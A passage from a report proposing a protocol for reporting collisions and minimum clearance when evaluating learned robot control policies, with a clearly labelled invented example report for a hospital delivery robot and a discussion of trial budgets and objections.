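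Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which 25 of 27 CONSORT items were reported more completely in journals that endorse CONSORT than in others. Endorsing journals may be better journals, so this doesn't prove that endorsement caused the difference. Still, this history is a reason to put collisions in the main results table rather than in an optional safety appendix.

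### A protocol for learned control policies

The table combines these recommendations with evidence from earlier sections. Requirements marked "Synthesis" follow from that evidence but do not appear in this form in any of the recommendations above.

| Item | What to report | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and detector | What counts as a collision, and which sensor or simulator flag detects it | Two detectors can give very different rates for the same episodes | Kress-Gazit and colleagues; Pham and colleagues |
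| Contact handling and termination | Whether the robot slides, stops or passes through, and what ends an episode | Contact handling changes success rates, and an early ending can cut off later harm | Handling: Pham and colleagues; termination: synthesis |
| Exposure | Episodes, hours, distance and encounters, plus missing episodes and human interventions | Readers need a denominator that matches their own use | Junqueira and colleagues; treatment of missing episodes: synthesis |
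| Joint outcomes | Goal reached or not, with and without a collision | Separate success and collision rates can hide unsafe successes | Pham and colleagues |
| Severity | Counts at or above each level, with speed or force and what the robot hit | Light contacts dominate a simple count | Force and damage: *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*; levels: synthesis from road-crash reporting |
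| Minimum clearance | The cumulative curve, the 5th and 1st percentiles, and the smallest value | A large average distance can coexist with collisions | Distributions: Francis and colleagues; this combination: synthesis |
| Results by seed | The outcomes and severe collisions of every trained policy | An average can hide one dangerous policy | Synthesis, building on Chan and colleagues |
| Interval method | The method, whether it is one-sided, and what it treats as independent | Episodes from one policy don't show how training runs vary | Abuelsamen; *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* |
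| Rules fixed in advance | Number of episodes, stopping rule, thresholds, and choice of seed and checkpoint | Choosing after seeing the results makes a policy look safer | Stopping: Hopewell and colleagues; seeds and checkpoints: synthesis |
| Severe episodes | A short account of every one | A count doesn't show the cause or how to prevent it | Synthesis of Junqueira and colleagues on serious harms and Kress-Gazit and colleagues on failures |
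| Targeted tests | A separate table, with the sampling method and any weights | Their failure rates don't describe ordinary operation | Synthesis |
| Raw data | One row per episode | Readers can apply their own thresholds and recalculate the intervals | Kress-Gazit and colleagues; Hopewell and colleagues |

Missing episodes matter more for rare failures than for success rates. The Toyota Research Institute's simulated tests lost 104 runs, about 0.2% of the total, for reasons such as failed uploads to cloud storage. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* lists every affected task, which is good practice. A loss that small can't change a success rate by much, but it is twice as large as a collision rate of 0.1%. If the simulator tended to crash during violent impacts, the missing episodes would also be the worst ones. The cautious approach is to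 count every missing episode as a collision. With 3,000 episodes, no recorded collisions and two missing episodes, this raises the upper bound on the collision rate from 0.10% to 0.21%.

Human interventions can hide policy failures in hardware trials. If an operator presses the emergency stop just before the robot reaches someone, the log records no contact, but the policy did not avoid the person. Authors should count these trials as failures and list the interventions separately, with the clearance at the moment of the stop.

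When a collision occurs, authors should say which part of the robot made contact, because the impact threshold depends on the part's shape. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes studies in which the threshold at the shoulder was about 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 newtons for a cylinder. By those figures, a 200-newton impact would be above the threshold for a wedge but below it for a cylinder.

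Fixing rules in advance can make a paper's own method look worse, and Pham and colleagues set a good example by accepting this. Before running the evaluation, they configured their collision guard to act at a clearance of 5 centimetres. A later check showed that 10 centimetres would have raised one agent's collision-free success rate from 39.2% to 47.0%. They report both rates but keep the original setting for their main results.

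The raw data for 10,000 episodes can fit in a file of about a megabyte, with one row per episode. Each row might hold the training seed, start state, outcome, object hit, closing speed, minimum clearance, minimum time to collision, duration and any intervention. Videos take far more space, so authors could release them only for the severe episodes and a random sample of the rest.

### An invented specimen

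Everything in this sample report is invented. It describes a simulated 80-kilogram delivery robot that has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and shares hospital corridors with people.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Policies | 10 training seeds, last checkpoint of each, 1,000 episodes per policy |
| Collision | Any contact with a person or object, from the simulator's contact flag, checked 25 times a second |
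| Severe collision | Contact with a person at a closing speed of at least 1 metre per second |
| Contact handling | The robot stops against whatever it hits and may then continue |
| End of episode | Arrival, a severe collision, or 90 seconds |
| Exposure | 10,000 episodes, 125 hours, 360 kilometres, 42,000 encounters within 2 metres of a person |
| Missing episodes | None |
| Rules fixed in advance | No early stopping, no discarded seeds, a 2% limit on each policy's collision rate, a near-miss threshold of 0.1 metres |
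| Intervals | Clustered resampling by policy for averages, Wilson intervals for single policies, one-sided Clopper–Pearson for upper bounds |

The main results table gives the joint outcomes for every seed:

| Seed | Success, no collision | Success with collision | Failure, no collision | Failure with collision | Severe collisions | 5th percentile of minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
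| 1 | 959 | 6 | 33 | 2 | 0 | 0.13 m |
| 2 | 959 | 8 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0.12 m |
| 3 | 953 | 5 | 41 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 m |
| 4 | 955 | 6 | 36 | 3 | 1 | 0.13 m |
| 5 | 960 | 9 | 28 | 3 | 0 | 0.12 m |
| 6 | 955 | 5 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0.14 m |
| 7 | 955 | 7 | 35 | 3 | 0 | 0.12 m |
| 8 | 954 | 7 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 0.13 m |
| 9 | 948 | 6 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 0.13 m |
| 10 | 912 | 31 | 28 | 29 | 5 | 0.00 m |
| All | 9,510 | 90 | 350 | 50 | 6 | 0.11 m |

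*Severity.* Of the 10,000 episodes, 140 had a collision of any kind, 38 had contact with a person, and 6 had a severe collision. The 140 include the 38, which include the 6.

*Severe episodes.* All five of policy 10's severe collisions began when someone stepped out of a doorway on the robot's left. The robot didn't slow down, and the closing speeds were between 1.3 and 1.9 metres per second. Policy 4's severe collision happened when the robot swerved around one person into another, at 1.1 metres per second.

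*Targeted tests.* Each policy also ran 200 episodes in which someone always stepped out of a doorway. Policy 10 had a severe collision in 31 of them, and the others had between 0 and 3 each. The rates above exclude these episodes.

*Distance plot.* The plot shows minimum clearance on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1 metre, and the share of episodes at or below it on the vertical axis. Each policy has a thin line, and a thick line shows all ten together. A second panel enlarges the bottom 15%. At zero clearance, nine of the thin lines start between 0.6% and 1.2%, and policy 10's starts at 6.0%. At the near-miss threshold, the nine are between 2.6% and 4.3%, and policy 10's is at 14.0%. The thick line rises from 1.4% to 4.5% between the same two points, so 3.1% of all episodes were near misses. The overall 1st percentile and the smallest value are both zero because more than 1% of episodes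 had a collision.

*Permitted conclusions.* In this simulator, the ten policies reached the goal in 96.0% of episodes and did so without a collision in 95.1%. They collided in 1.4% of episodes (95% interval 0.7% to 2.5%). Policy 10 exceeded the 2% limit, with a collision rate of 6.0% (4.7% to 7.6%). The upper bound for each of the other policies is below 2%. The share of training runs that produce a policy over the limit could be from 0.3% to 45%. Eight policies had no severe collisions, so the upper bound on each one's severe-collision rate is 0.3%. There were no hardware trials, so the results don't show how often a real robot would injure someone.

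The success rate, which is the usual summary, would have hidden most of this. Policy 10's success rate is 94.3%, only about one percentage point below the next lowest, but it collided five times as often as the policy with the next highest collision rate. At 200 trips a day, it would have about one severe collision a day.

Policy 3's collision rate of 0.6% is the lowest among the ten policies, so a team that wants to deploy it should instead report its collision rate on new episodes.

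### Three budgets

Few teams can run 10,000 episodes on every policy, and hardware trials are much scarcer. Nearly all of the protocol's items still apply with fewer trials, so a smaller evaluation mostly limits the claims a paper can make.

| Budget | Possible split | 95% upper bound if no collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hardware trials | One policy, one task | 13.9% |
| 1,000 simulated episodes | One policy | 0.30% |
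| 1,000 simulated episodes | Ten policies, 100 episodes each | 3.0% for each policy |
| 100,000 simulated episodes | Thirty policies, 3,000 episodes each, then 10,000 fresh episodes for the chosen one | 0.10% for each policy, 0.03% for the chosen one |

Twenty hardware trials can reveal a policy that collides often. If the true rate is 30%, the chance of seeing no collision is less than one in 1,000. But 20 trials without a collision can't support a claim that collisions are rare. With so few trials, the paper can plot all 20 minimum clearances as dots and describe each trial in a sentence, which is more useful than a percentile. If the aim is to bound one policy's collision rate, the paper should use all 20 trials on that policy. Splitting them among four policies would leave five trials for each, and the upper bound on each policy's collision rate would be 45% even if none of them collided.

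The team can also use those trials to check the simulator, by recreating the same 20 starting positions in simulation and comparing speeds, stopping distances and clearances. Agreement over 20 trials doesn't validate the simulator for rare events, but if the real robot regularly stops 30 centimetres later than the simulated one, the simulator is clearly inaccurate.

A team with 1,000 simulated episodes has to decide whether its claim is about one policy or the training method. Running all 1,000 on one policy can measure a collision rate of around 1%, since 10 collisions would give an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, but it gives no information about other training runs. Running ten policies for 100 episodes each would probably have revealed the high collision rate of policy 10 in the specimen, which would have had about six collisions. It would give little information about severe collisions, since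 even policy 10 would have no severe collisions in about 60% of 100-episode tests. Either split can support a useful clearance curve, but only 10 of the 1,000 episodes lie at or below the 1st percentile.

With 100,000 episodes, a team can study both the method and the policy it plans to deploy. If none of thirty policies exceeds the limit, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 9.5% of training runs produce one that does. The 10,000 fresh episodes then give a fair test of the chosen policy. Training thirty policies may take more resources than testing them. In that case, the team could reasonably train ten and test each for 9,000 episodes, but even if none of the ten exceeds the limit, up to 26% of training runs could produce a policy that does.

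At this scale, simulator error becomes the main concern. If a paper has an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.03% from simulation and 13.9% from 20 hardware trials, it should report both, label them clearly, and not pool the episodes. Some of the effort may be better put into targeted tests or measuring the real robot's brakes and sensors.

### Objections

If space is short, the main text needs only the total row of the specimen's results table, a small clearance plot, the number of severe collisions and a sentence on each policy that exceeded the limit. The rest can go in a supplement, as both CONSORT papers suggest for detailed results. The collision count should also appear in the abstract, because many people read nothing else. Junqueira and colleagues ask for harms to be reported there for the same reason.

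Counts of rare failures are worth reporting even when a single paper's estimates are noisy, because other people can combine the counts. A 1st percentile from 100 episodes is close to useless, and a paper can reasonably omit it. But if ten labs each test the same policy for 100 episodes under the same conditions and see no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate is 3.0% for each lab alone and 0.3% for their pooled results. Pooling works only if all ten labs report their zeros and define collisions the same way.

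Time and repairs limit how many hardware trials a lab can run. Abuelsamen calculates that comparing two policies on three tasks under the survey's protocol would take 942 real trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. Automation can help. AutoEval, an automated test station for robot arms, completed about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions, but it records only success or failure, so a lab would have to add contact detection. This report's protocol doesn't require more hardware trials than a team already runs, though answering a collision question and measuring the closest approach add some work to each trial. A paper can limit its claims to what its number of trials supports.

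The protocol could also penalise honest authors, and this is harder to fix. A paper that reports six severe collisions looks worse than one whose authors never checked. Reviewers can reduce the problem by treating a missing collision count as missing data, not as zero, and by judging whether a paper's claims match its evidence, but they may not do this consistently. Abuelsamen sees no sign that reviewers reward 57 matched trials on one task over 20 unmatched trials on five tasks. A requirement from conferences and journals would work better than voluntary reporting because it would apply to every paper.

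Finally, a team that reports collisions and clearance may train a robot that barely moves. The joint outcome table makes this visible because it lists collision-free failures next to successes. In the pancake test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the policy with no collisions in 23 trials finished the task only four times, although this was because it had trouble picking up the pancake, not because it was too cautious. Papers should also report completion times, since a slow robot can reach its goal just before the time limit on every trip.

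A robot can avoid collisions without becoming less useful. When Pham and colleagues added their guard to five agents in a simulator that blocks movement after contact, success rates rose by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, mostly because the agents stopped getting stuck. When the simulator allowed sliding, overall success stayed about the same. Both results come from scenes without moving people, where turning away from a wall causes little delay. In a crowded corridor, a robot that always gives way might never get through, so the report has to show how the robot trades off collisions against delays.
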